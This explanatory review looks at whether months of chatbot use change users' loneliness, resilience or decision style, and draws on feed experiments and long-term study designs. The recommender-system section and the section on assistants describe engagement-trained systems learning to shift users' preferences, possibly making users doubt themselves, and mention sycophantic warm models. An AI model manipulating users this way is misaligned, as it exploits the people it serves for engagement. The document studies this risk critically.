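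In *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, Lucas (2023) rejects the simple version of this model because it doesn't account for stable traits. A popular alternative, the random-intercept model, gives each person their own long-term average. Researchers can use it to test whether people feel lonelier than usual after using chatbots more than usual.

*Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* argues that the random-intercept model is not inherently better than the simpler cross-lagged model. Hamaker (2023) notes in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* that defenders of the simpler model say many theories concern longer-lasting differences between people. This objection matters for cumulative effects because, if years of steady use had slowly made someone lonelier, the random-intercept model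 would treat much of that change as a stable trait.

Neither model can rule out an event that affects both chatbot use and loneliness. If Hanna's closest friend moved abroad in March, she might talk to her assistant more that spring and feel lonelier by the summer, once she realised how rarely they would meet. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as breakups and relocations, which did not predict greater chatbot use. Folk still cautioned against calling the pattern a "spiral", because other things could be changing in people's lives.

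*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so at the second survey, when people with more intensive use reported slightly lower well-being and less time with others in person. The researchers think that sustained use displaced time with people. However, they measured time with others only in the second survey, so some users could have turned to the app because their friends had drifted away.

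Of the original sample, 63% did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website and the researchers could not contact them. Those who did return had started with lower well-being and less intensive use. The analysis corrected for these differences, but a correction can only partly make up for losing that much of the sample.

### Months after the start of a trial

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by deciding who uses a chatbot and then measuring people months later. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* returned to a 2024 trial with two groups. In one, 89 people talked to an assistant for at least ten minutes a day about social and emotional matters, such as managing stress, while the 60 people in the other carried on as usual. After five weeks, the first group felt more attached to the AI, but neither group reported a measurable rise in dependence on it.

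A year later, 114 of the 149 answered another survey. The researchers compared the original groups on eight outcomes, including dependence, problematic use and loneliness, and found no clear differences after allowing for the number of tests. This is only mild evidence against a lasting effect, because with groups of 69 and 45 people the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. The group that had chatted daily was somewhat lonelier. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time on a single test, but if the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one such difference would be about 18%.

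The researchers then pooled the groups to see what predicted problematic use, meaning use that people find hard to control and that interferes with their lives. People with stronger motives for using AI in 2024 scored higher on problematic use a year later, whether they had wanted information, entertainment, company or an escape from their problems. Problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (0.69) than with how often people used AI (0.44). The researchers conclude that the risk comes from gradually shifting toward emotional use.

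They did not observe any drift, though, because they asked about emotional use only once, in the same survey as problematic use. The problematic-use scale also covers turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety or helplessness, which is much the same as using it to manage feelings, so scores on the two questionnaires would correlate to some extent whatever effect AI had on people. Only 7 of the 114 participants scored above the midpoint of the problematic-use scale. The wider evidence for addiction is also weak. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies that fell short of showing either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

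The longest trial had the most encouraging results. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes how Lu and Guo randomly divided 120 severely lonely Chinese students into two groups. One group followed a detailed plan for using Replika, which included regularly telling it how they felt and completing psychological assessments. The comparison group had access to counselling and mental health events, and the researchers encouraged teachers to pay attention to these students' needs. After one, three and five months, the Replika group was less lonely and less socially anxious than the comparison group. It also gained more in social confidence and resilience.

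This trial provides rare evidence on resilience over months of chatbot use, and it goes against the worry that comfort weakens people. But if the students rated their own resilience, as people do in most such trials, Replika's encouragement alone could have raised their scores. The students probably also knew which group the researchers expected to improve. One group had a demanding programme of regular conversation while the other had optional services, so regular conversation with anyone might have worked as well. The students were still in the programme at each measurement, so the results don't show how much of any gain would remain if they stopped.

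### Taking the assistant away

Researchers can study people who already use AI by asking them to stop. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) recruited 102 adults who had used role-play companions, which are chatbots that play a character such as a friend or a romantic partner. Participants chatted with characters on the researchers' own platform for seven days, then went seven days without it. They completed a depression questionnaire at the start, after the first week and at the end.

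Deng and colleagues sorted people into four groups, three of them vulnerable, by their initial depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Depression scores fell in two of the vulnerable groups during the week of chatting. In the "mild distress" group, one of those two, scores rose again during the week without chatting. The researchers interpret this as short-term relief that masked a longer-term deterioration.

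The evidence for that rise is very weak. The group had ten people, and the study had no comparison group. The reported p-value of 0.040 also doesn't match the test statistic of 1.05, which would give a p-value of about 0.29. If the statistic is correct, chance could easily explain the rise. Even a real rise might only have returned people to where they started, which would mean that the relief had worn off, not that the chatbot had harmed them.

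A deactivation study, which pays randomly chosen users to stop using a technology for a time, is a much stronger test. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Of those who finished the fourteen-day version, 81% complied fully.

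The table shows how the two-week group differed from the one-day group, in SD.

| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.10 lower | 0.16 lower |
| Social support | 0.10 higher | Not reported |
| In-person interactions | 0.18 higher | Not reported |
| Feeling competent | No clear difference at the end | 0.18 higher |
| Feeling autonomous | No clear difference at the end | 0.18 higher |
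| Emotional state | No clear difference | No clear difference |

In daily reports, the two-week group also had more social interactions than the one-day group, and the gap widened as the days passed. They did not work noticeably more or less. In about 8% of their written comments, people described asking others for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as recipes from relatives.

This is different from losing an AI friend, since about 84% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity and only about 3% of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The comfort involved here is probably saved effort. Asking her assistant about a payroll rule is easier for Hanna than walking over to a colleague's desk, but she misses a chance to chat with the colleague about her weekend.

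The result provides little evidence about whether years of AI use gradually made people lonelier. Loneliness that goes away within two weeks of giving up AI is mostly an effect of current use. If years of use had also left a lasting effect, both groups would have brought it into the experiment, and comparing them could not reveal it.

### Dropout and expectations

In the two-week group, 86% of people completed the survey at the end of the intervention, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The bonus for complying was $80 in the two-week group and $5.71 in the one-day group, which probably explains much of the gap. The gap matters if the extra people who left the one-day group were becoming less lonely than those who stayed.

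In a rough calculation that simply compares final scores, those extra dropouts would need to have improved by about 0.7 SD more than the people who stayed to account for the whole effect on loneliness, which is implausible. But an extra improvement of only about 0.1 SD would be enough to make the effect statistically insignificant. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data to allow for dropout and got similar estimates, so the effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

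Expectations are harder to control for, because everyone knew how long they were giving up AI. Someone who has gone two weeks without it may expect to feel closer to people and answer accordingly. The one-day group was partly meant to reduce this problem, since its members also gave up AI, but one day without it hardly creates the same expectations as fourteen.

People's answers may not have been entirely reliable. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group reported spending less time on AI than the other group, by 0.43 SD, but the ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no clear difference. The records are noisy and leave out other assistants, so the reports and the records could both be accurate. The two-week group also did not report a clearly better mood, which counts against a general wish to please the researchers.

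Everyone in the sample had said they would give up AI for $40 a week, so the study excluded people who would have demanded much more, perhaps because they depended on it.

### After people returned to AI

The lower loneliness two weeks later is the closest thing to carryover in this experiment, but it would be carryover from the break rather than from AI. For example, someone who started having lunch with a colleague during the break might have kept doing so. The increase from 0.10 to 0.16 SD is well within the margin of error, so it is not good evidence that the benefit kept growing.

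The researchers also didn't hold both groups to the same level of AI use during the follow-up, which they would have needed to do to isolate any lasting effect of the break. If the two-week group really was still using AI less, that lower use could explain why its members were still less lonely.

The results for competence (feeling capable) and autonomy (feeling that one's actions are one's own choice) are more relevant to how people decide. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these benefits may take longer than two weeks to develop. Pride in completing a difficult task may also have contributed, although it should have been strongest at the end of the break, when there was no clear difference. The result for autonomy was borderline once the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. They didn't give people a decision to make without AI, so we don't know whether those who felt more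 capable decided any better.

### Longer-held accounts

The break reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes a larger part of people's routines over time, so giving it up changes more of their day. This looks consistent with a cumulative effect, which would grow with exposure.

But the researchers could randomise only how long people gave up AI, not when they had opened their accounts. People who signed up in ChatGPT's first months may differ from those who joined in 2026. For example, they might more often work alone at a computer and so have more to gain from asking colleagues for help. The break would then help them more even if the extra years of use had changed nothing.

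The time people spent on AI each day made no detectable difference to the effect. That fits poorly with the idea that exposure simply adds up, since two hours a day for a year is far more than 15 minutes a day. Even if years of use did cause the larger effect, a larger drop in loneliness within two weeks would suggest a stronger habit that people can still break quickly.

### Relief and loneliness

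Several of these studies found that chatbots relieve loneliness, while others found that they make it worse. The conflict is partly about timing, since a person could feel better after every chat and still see less of their friends over the year. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* cites experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when users felt heard. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are fine if there is nothing else to eat but a poor replacement for meals.

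*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* similarly proposes that support from AI reassures lonely students but may make real conversations more uncomfortable. If so, the same replies could reduce loneliness in one way while increasing it in another.

The studies also differ in what they compare chatbots with. Lu and Guo compared a structured Replika programme with ordinary student support, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared everyday use of AI with two weeks without it. Fortune (2026) mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and loneliness fell, but that alone can't show whether it would have fallen without the chatbot. UBC Psychology reports that in the trial comparing a chatbot with a fellow student, the chatbot appeared to ease negative mood but did less for loneliness than the student did.

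Dunn says it remains unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people. Lu and Guo's result fits the idea that chatbots help people who have nobody to talk to and harm people who do, since a chatbot can't replace much company if a student has hardly any. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among companion users who had limited social networks and sought emotional support from AI. That could reflect who seeks such support rather than what it does to them.

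The randomised evidence leans toward AI use making ordinary users slightly lonelier. Zhao's experiment took AI away, while the large French trial added daily personal conversations with it, and both found that people were lonelier with more AI. Participants' expectations could have affected either result, but they are less likely to explain both, because the French participants found their AI conversations more pleasant than the control group did and still became lonelier.

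Using AI can also lead people to do something hard that they might otherwise avoid. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment by Dunn and colleagues in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half of them prepared for it with an AI, while the other half used an AI for something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The experiment doesn't show whether they would need to prepare with an AI for the next one too.

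## What recommender systems show about repeated exposure

Few experiments on AI assistants have lasted longer than a month. Researchers have had more time to study recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos people see next on services such as Facebook, X and YouTube. A single post rarely changes anyone, so people who have scrolled daily for years should be a good group for studying whether small effects add up. Experiments on recommender systems have mostly measured political attitudes and mood, so they are more useful for judging whether effects accumulate than which dispositions an assistant might alter.

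### Why a system might change what people want

A simple recommender picks whatever a person is most likely to click on next, but companies increasingly train recommenders to maximise engagement over a longer period. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that such a system can increase engagement either by finding what people like or by shifting their preferences toward something easier to satisfy.

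Suppose a video service recommends one video at a time to Hanna. In January she clicks on 60% of the cookery videos it offers and 40% of the videos about celebrity quarrels. After four celebrity videos she acquires a taste for them, and from then on she clicks on 90%. A short-sighted system always offers cookery, because that is the better bet for the next click. Over ten recommendations it gets on average

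10 × 0.6 = 6 clicks

A far-sighted system offers celebrity quarrels every time and gets

4 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.9 = 7 clicks

Showing Hanna celebrity videos gets fewer clicks at first but is ahead by the seventh recommendation. If she still had her January tastes, though, ten celebrity videos would get only four clicks. The system can learn this strategy without anyone intending it, by finding through trial and error that one sequence of videos gets more clicks than another.

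Carroll and colleagues demonstrated the effect with simulated users. They represented each user's preferences and each item as lists of numbers, *u* and *x*, and defined engagement as *u* · *x*, which is high when the two match. They then scored the same items against the users' initial preferences.

| System | Engagement | Same items, judged by starting preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
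| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Far-sighted, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The far-sighted system got the most engagement by showing people things that would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The short-sighted system also shifted preferences, though less, so a developer can't entirely prevent these shifts by rewarding only the next click.

This shows that the incentive can exist, but not that any real system acts on it. The researchers designed the simulated users to drift toward preferences that suited what they expected to see, and they chose a setting in which a system that plans ahead would benefit from the drift. They say that nobody has yet measured how often harmful shifts happen in practice. Some shifts are welcome, since people's tastes change anyway, so the penalty also used a second benchmark, the preferences that users would have developed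 if recommendations had been random.

### Experiments that changed the feed

For three months around the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with Meta to replace the usual ranking in consenting users' Facebook and Instagram feeds with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. But their political knowledge, polarization and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

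*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on echo chambers, in which people hear mostly from those who already agree with them. For a randomly chosen half of the 23,377 participants, the researchers moved down all posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. These posts fell from 53.7% of what these participants saw to 36.2%, or from 143 a day to 92.

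The researchers detected no effect on any of eight political attitudes, including affective polarization (feeling warmer toward one's own party than toward the other). They ruled out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations in either direction. People were also more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the change.

An algorithm can also create a filter bubble by recommending more of what someone has already watched. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on an imitation of YouTube. Participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the last video, while for others the recommendations were evenly split. In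 a separate experiment, the researchers chose the videos and showed some participants increasingly extreme ones.

Across four experiments with 8,883 people, the recommendations affected what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Each person had only one session of 15 to 30 minutes, so the experiments can't show how much of any effect would last until a second session.

Other researchers have changed feeds without the platforms' help, using a browser extension that rearranges posts as they load. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) reports a ten-day experiment of this kind on X with 1,256 people. Moving posts that expressed hostility to the other party up or down in the feed changed participants' affective polarization.

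*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer experiment, with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit over six months around the 2024 election. It tested five alternative algorithms, most of which promoted posts likely to appeal across political divides. Together these narrowed the gap in people's feelings toward the two parties by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. On the researchers' combined index of affective polarization, the effect was only 0.03 SD. Well-being did not detectably change. The browser extension that applied the algorithms worked only on desktop computers, so people who also scrolled on their phones still saw the ordinary feed there.

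### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments removed influences that people had lived with for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both adding and removing a feed algorithm. In 2023, X let users choose between its algorithm and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other and paid them to keep to it for seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the algorithm beforehand.

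Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no detectable effect, and the results rule out a liberal shift as large as 0.12 SD.

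The accounts people follow may explain part of the difference. The algorithm showed users more posts from conservative activists, and people who switched to it began following more of these activists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so the activists' posts still appear after the user turns the algorithm off. Among people who had used the algorithm for seven weeks, the share of posts in their chronological feeds that came from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than among people who had never switched.

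This is carryover, but the lasting change may have been to users' lists of accounts rather than to the users themselves. If they had cleared those lists, their views might have drifted back. The researchers also didn't switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people, so they inferred rather than observed that the new attitudes would last.

Selection could explain some of the asymmetry too. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more educated, and they may have reacted differently to new material for reasons nobody measured. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had measured.

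The experiment shifted opinions about events in the news but did not detectably change two more settled attitudes, party loyalty and affective polarization. If risk tolerance is more like party loyalty than like an opinion about a court case, this result counts somewhat against the premise that repeated exposure alters dispositions.

### Leaving social media

Deactivation studies test a bigger change, because people give up the whole platform. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these studies. The researchers randomly assigned 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users to give up their platform for either six weeks or one week before the 2020 election. People who gave up Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 SD better on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety than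 those who gave it up for one. For Instagram the difference was 0.041 SD, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

Studies of shorter breaks from Facebook give similar figures. Two of the lead researchers had worked on an earlier experiment, published in 2020, which had 2,844 participants according to NDTV's *36,000 People Quit Social Media For Six Weeks*. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports that four weeks without Facebook raised those participants' well-being by 0.09 SD. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports an experiment during the 2022 French presidential election and estimates an effect of 0.05 SD when its result is combined with earlier ones.

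In the 2020 experiments, people who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from using their phones less. People who give up AI assistants may also replace them with something else, in which case the effect of a break depends partly on the replacement.

Allcott and colleagues also applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data. The results differed from the experimental ones, sometimes in one direction and sometimes in the other. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people who chose to use chatbots more were lonelier.

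These studies measured the effect of current use. In the 2020 experiments, people reported after the break how they had felt over the past four weeks, and they had spent most or all of that time off the platform. As with the two-week break from AI, comparing the groups can't show whether years of earlier use had done lasting harm.

### A more comfortable feed

None of these experiments has risk tolerance, resilience or decision style as a main outcome. The same is true of a two-week trial planned for 23 countries, whose main outcomes are news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes to other groups and well-being (*Testing the causal impact of social media reduction around the globe*).

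Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the effects of comfort. For six weeks, their browser extension hid rude and disrespectful posts from a randomly chosen group within a sample of 664 people. The others saw their normal feeds or had a similar number of random posts hidden. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD in the group that had rude posts hidden. Hiding random posts had no such effect, so the increase was not simply due to seeing fewer posts.

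Loneliness also rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the researchers think this increase explains much of the harm. Some of the rude posts came from people the users knew or from their own political side, and hiding them cut users off from what those people were arguing about. The effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users rather than big accounts.

Someone who has more symptoms despite encountering less hostility may be coping worse, but to measure resilience the researchers would also have needed to record the other stress in people's lives. Symptoms were still higher at a follow-up twelve weeks after the start, which the researchers consider evidence against a brief adjustment reaction. This is evidence of carryover only if the hidden posts had been visible again for long enough before the follow-up.

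The result also needs confirmation, because the sample was small and a team with some of the same researchers found something different. Stray and colleagues tested five algorithms, which together had no detectable effect on well-being. Both results could be right, because only one of the five moved toxic posts down, which is milder than hiding them.

### The dispute over null results

Researchers disagree about why most feed experiments find little effect. One possibility is that feeds really do have little effect. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* connects such results to a long tradition of "minimal effects" in communication research. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that persuasion is difficult and often temporary, and that Facebook supplies only a small part of what most people read and hear. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw on Facebook,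 so even a large change to the feed may only slightly change someone's exposure to politics.

The World Happiness Report (2026), by contrast, argues that social media is causing harm at a population level. It counts harms such as cyberbullying, sextortion, depression and anxiety, and relies partly on trends among adolescents, while the Meta feed experiments asked adults about politics. The findings conflict less than they appear to, because a feed could make teenagers miserable without changing adults' politics.

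Another possibility is that the experiments were too short. If effects built up steadily, longer experiments should tend to find larger effects, but the table shows no such pattern.

| Experiment | Length | Change to the feed | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Hu and colleagues | One session | Slanted recommendations | Little or none |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 10 days | More or fewer hostile posts | About 2 points out of 100 |
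| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | Algorithm on | 0.12 SD on policy and news, none detected on polarization |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 7 weeks | Algorithm off | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 3 months | Fewer like-minded posts | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | 3 months | Chronological order | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | 6 months | Five alternative algorithms | About 1.5 points out of 100 |

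The two browser-extension experiments are the easiest to compare because both measured feelings toward the parties. In the simple model of accumulation, if 99% of each day's change survived to the next day, four months of exposure would have about seven times the effect of ten days. The 2.1 points that Stray and colleagues report for the ten-day experiment would then become about 15. In the longer experiment, with a final survey up to about four months into the treatment, they found 1.5 points. The algorithms differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the effects level off quickly, as the researchers also suspect.

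The third explanation is that users had already changed before the experiments began. Imagine that years of like-minded posts had pushed people's polarization up to a ceiling and that Nyhan and colleagues then removed some of those posts. How much polarization would fall depends on how fast the old effect fades. After *n* days, the share of it that has gone is

1 − *r*ⁿ

where *r* is the share that survives each day. The surveys took place about nine weeks into the experiment, on average. With *r* at 0.99, nearly half of the old effect would have faded by then. A drop of less than 0.12 SD would mean that the removed posts had contributed no more than about 0.25 SD in the first place. With *r* at 0.999, only about 6% would have faded, and the posts could have contributed almost 2 SD without the researchers noticing. An effect that large is implausible, but the experiment alone can't exclude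 it. The null result is therefore good evidence against large effects that fade over a few months and weak evidence against changes that last for years.

Nyhan and colleagues accept that they could not capture the effects of earlier use. They checked whether people who had joined Facebook more recently responded differently, and found no sign that they did. That counts against changes that build up over many years, but not against changes that happen in a new user's first weeks and then stop. The results from X fit the second pattern, since people new to the algorithm changed within seven weeks and people already used to it did not change back.

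Changes in mood offer a rough way to check whether joining a platform does lasting damage. If it did, the platform's arrival should have hurt people more than a break from it helps them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite a study in which Facebook's arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (SD). Breaks from Facebook improve mood by 0.05 to 0.09 SD. The similar sizes suggest that most of the harm to mood is reversible, although early Facebook had no news feed and its users were all students.

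### From feeds to assistants

An assistant can adapt to its user more closely than a feed can. Li and colleagues note that a feed learns from signals such as clicks, follows and the time people spend on a post. Hanna tells her assistant what she is afraid of, and it can ask her for more detail. A feed has to choose from posts other people have written, while an assistant can write a reply to her particular objection. She also tells it about her job, her sister and her headaches, so an assumption it makes about one may affect its advice on another. Li and colleagues hypothesize that all this could tighten the feedback loop between what a user reveals and what she sees next.

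People also use feeds and assistants differently. Hanna scrolls through a feed to pass the time, but she consults her assistant when she has a decision to make and hasn't made up her mind. In the Korean pension experiment, 81% of people changed their portfolio after a single AI recommendation. The small effects of feeds are therefore only mildly reassuring about assistants. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found that a chat with an ordinary assistant brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

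Part of a feed's influence comes from other people, and that part doesn't apply to AI assistants. If hiding rude posts makes users lonely because it hides posts from their friends, we can't use that finding to predict what happens when an assistant softens its own replies.

Training assistants to maximise future use would create the same incentive to change users' preferences. If people who doubt their own judgment come back more often, a system trained this way could gain by making users doubt themselves, just as the video service gained by giving Hanna a taste for celebrity quarrels. Training on ratings of single replies creates a weaker incentive of this kind, because each rating is given before the user has had time to change.

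An assistant's memory could also carry earlier effects forward, as followed accounts did on X. Suppose Hanna's assistant has stored a note that she values security. Even if its developer later trained the model to be less cautious, the note could still tilt the assistant's advice toward staying in her job. Hanna could remove that influence by deleting the note, but this would not restore her risk tolerance if months of cautious replies had already lowered it.

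## Study designs that could detect a cumulative effect

To test the worry about comfort directly, researchers would have to estimate one quantity. It is the difference in unaided behaviour, after a washout, between people who used a comfort-leaning assistant for months and people who used an otherwise identical neutral one:

*Δ* = average *Y* after the comfort version − average *Y* after the neutral version

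The outcome *Y* is a score for risk tolerance, resilience or decision style. Researchers assign the two versions of the assistant at random, because otherwise anxious people might mostly end up with the soothing one. Both versions are equally capable, so a difference between the groups can't come from the benefits of having an assistant. A washout period, in which both groups get the same treatment, gives passing moods time to fade. Participants then take the test alone, so researchers can't mistake obedience to the assistant for a change in the person.

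It is hard to make two assistants "otherwise identical". Kirk's warm models, for example, were also more sycophantic. Both versions should give the same facts and warnings at about the same length, and differ only in which option they favor. The researchers also need a rule for cases where two kinds of comfort conflict, such as when praise for Hanna's bakery plan would soothe her but encourage a risk. In a study of risk tolerance, the comfort version could always favor the safer option.

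The neutral version shouldn't tilt toward the bolder option either. Researchers could check this beforehand by showing some people only the facts of a set of dilemmas and others the neutral replies. The two groups should choose the safe option about equally often.

### Google's advertising experiments

Google has measured a similar effect for advertisements. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the company tested whether people who see many poor ads on its search pages gradually learn to ignore them, which its researchers call ads blindness.

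The researchers kept users in the same groups, usually for about three months, and changed the ads that one group saw. If a group sees more ads, its clicks change at once, simply because the page is different. This immediate effect also varies with the season and with other changes to the site, which can hide the slower change in users. They found it practically impossible to correct for this variation with statistical models.

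In one experiment, researchers showed two groups different ads for three months, then showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how readily people clicked had to come from what they had seen before. The researchers also compared the groups under identical treatment beforehand to check that they started out alike.

With this method alone, the researchers would have had no results until the end. So each day they also took a fresh random sample of people who almost always saw the normal ads and showed them the altered ads for that day only. The long-term group saw the same altered ads that day, so if its members clicked less than the one-day group, the reason was their earlier exposure.

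*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that users' readiness to click on ads rose or fell depending on the quality of the ads they had previously seen or clicked on. Across ten changes to the ads, this readiness moved toward a new level along roughly exponential curves, as the simple model of accumulation predicts when a constant share of the change fades each day. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, although a short test might have suggested that more ads would bring in more money.

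The experiments show that researchers can detect small changes in people's habits over months. But Hanna's willingness to change jobs would be harder to measure, because no website records it the way Google's own pages record every ad click. The one-day comparison would also work less well for assistants, because someone used to a neutral assistant might notice if its manner changed overnight.

Google could also start measuring as soon as the treatment ended, while a study of dispositions should wait longer because effects can fade. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports an experiment with podcasts on Spotify in which large effects shrank quickly, and in some cases disappeared, once the treatment was over.

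If 97% of a change survives each day (*r* = 0.97), 40% is left after 30 days and 6% after 90. If 99% survives, 74% is left after 30 days and 40% after 90. Testing people at both points would therefore show whether any of the change remained and provide an estimate of *r*.

A washout fails if participants' exposure to AI still differs during it. For example, someone used to a comforting assistant might look for another one. Asking everyone to give up AI would be riskier than giving everyone the neutral version, because Zhao's experiment suggests that a break has effects of its own.

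### Crossing dose with duration

A single early reply might cause all of the difference that remains after the washout, so that difference alone would not show that the effect had grown with exposure. Researchers could test for growth by randomising both how strongly the assistant leans toward comfort and how long people use it.

A study could assign some people to use the comfort version for one month and others for eight. A cumulative effect would be larger after eight months and would persist after the washout. A lasting lesson from one early reply would also persist, but it would be about as large after one month as after eight. In the simple model with *r* at 0.99, eight months produce about 3.5 times as much change as one month. With *r* at 0.90, they produce nearly the same change.

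*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which Pandora, an American music service, exposed almost 35 million listeners to one of nine levels of advertising for 21 months. Listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a month-long experiment would have suggested.

How long such a trial needs to run depends on the outcome it measures. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes another Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect of ads on listening took over a year to level off, while the effect on paid subscriptions took less than six months. Risk tolerance and decision style might also change at different speeds.

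Kirk and colleagues randomised only the dose of warmth. Randomising the duration as well takes far more participants. To test whether the effect is 0.10 SD larger after eight months than after one, researchers have to compare two differences instead of two averages, which requires twice as many groups and twice as many people in each.

People may also use a model less if its lean is too strong. Kirk's participants liked the warmest model less than a moderately warm one. In a longer trial, people assigned the strongest lean could therefore end up with less exposure than people assigned a milder one.

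### Staggered starts

Another way to vary exposure is to start people at different times. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, explain how this works for software at Microsoft. Researchers divide users at random into several groups, keep one on the old version, and move the others to the new version one group at a time. They then compare early and late starters on the same date:

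*δ* = average for early starters − average for late starters

Both groups have the new version on that date, so the difference between them comes from the extra time the early starters have had with it. A recession that made everyone cautious in June would affect both groups and cancel out.

An experiment on Microsoft's news page shows how an effect can change as people get used to a product. When Microsoft changed a button to open a mail app instead of Outlook.com, clicks on it rose by 28%, an apparent success, but the increase shrank rapidly day by day. The researchers think the extra clicks came from confused users, who stopped once they understood the change.

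With *n* people split equally into *k* groups, the variance of *δ* is 2*kσ*²/*n*, where *σ* is the SD of individual scores. Sadeghi and colleagues propose a method that needs fewer people. It uses only two groups and measures how the gap between them has changed since the first period. The variance of that estimate is 8(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*n*, where *ρ* is the correlation between a person's scores in two periods. A staggered trial with eight monthly starts and a group that never starts has nine groups, so if *ρ* is 0.5, it needs 4.5 times as many people as the two-group method for the same precision.

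The cheaper method can mislead if comfort has a stronger effect at some times than others. For example, if cautious advice matters more during a recession, the gap between the two groups would widen when a recession began, even if no effect had accumulated. A compromise is to use only two starting dates.

Staggered starts can't show whether an effect lasts, because the early and late starters are both still using the new version when researchers compare them. A staggered design also needs a washout at the end. People who wait months for the new version may also lose interest and drop out.

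### Holdback groups inside companies

The companies that run assistants could do much larger studies than any university. A company can keep a small random share of users on an old version while everyone else gets the new one, and compare the two groups years later. Facebook has such a group, which it shields from the changes it is testing. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Collis) used that group as a nine-year experiment on advertising.

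Few companies run long experiments, even on changes that matter to them. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical experiments last between three days and three months, and the researchers could name only seven platforms that had run longer tests of single features. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) reports that WeChat Search ran only two such tests in the period the paper covers, because of the cost.

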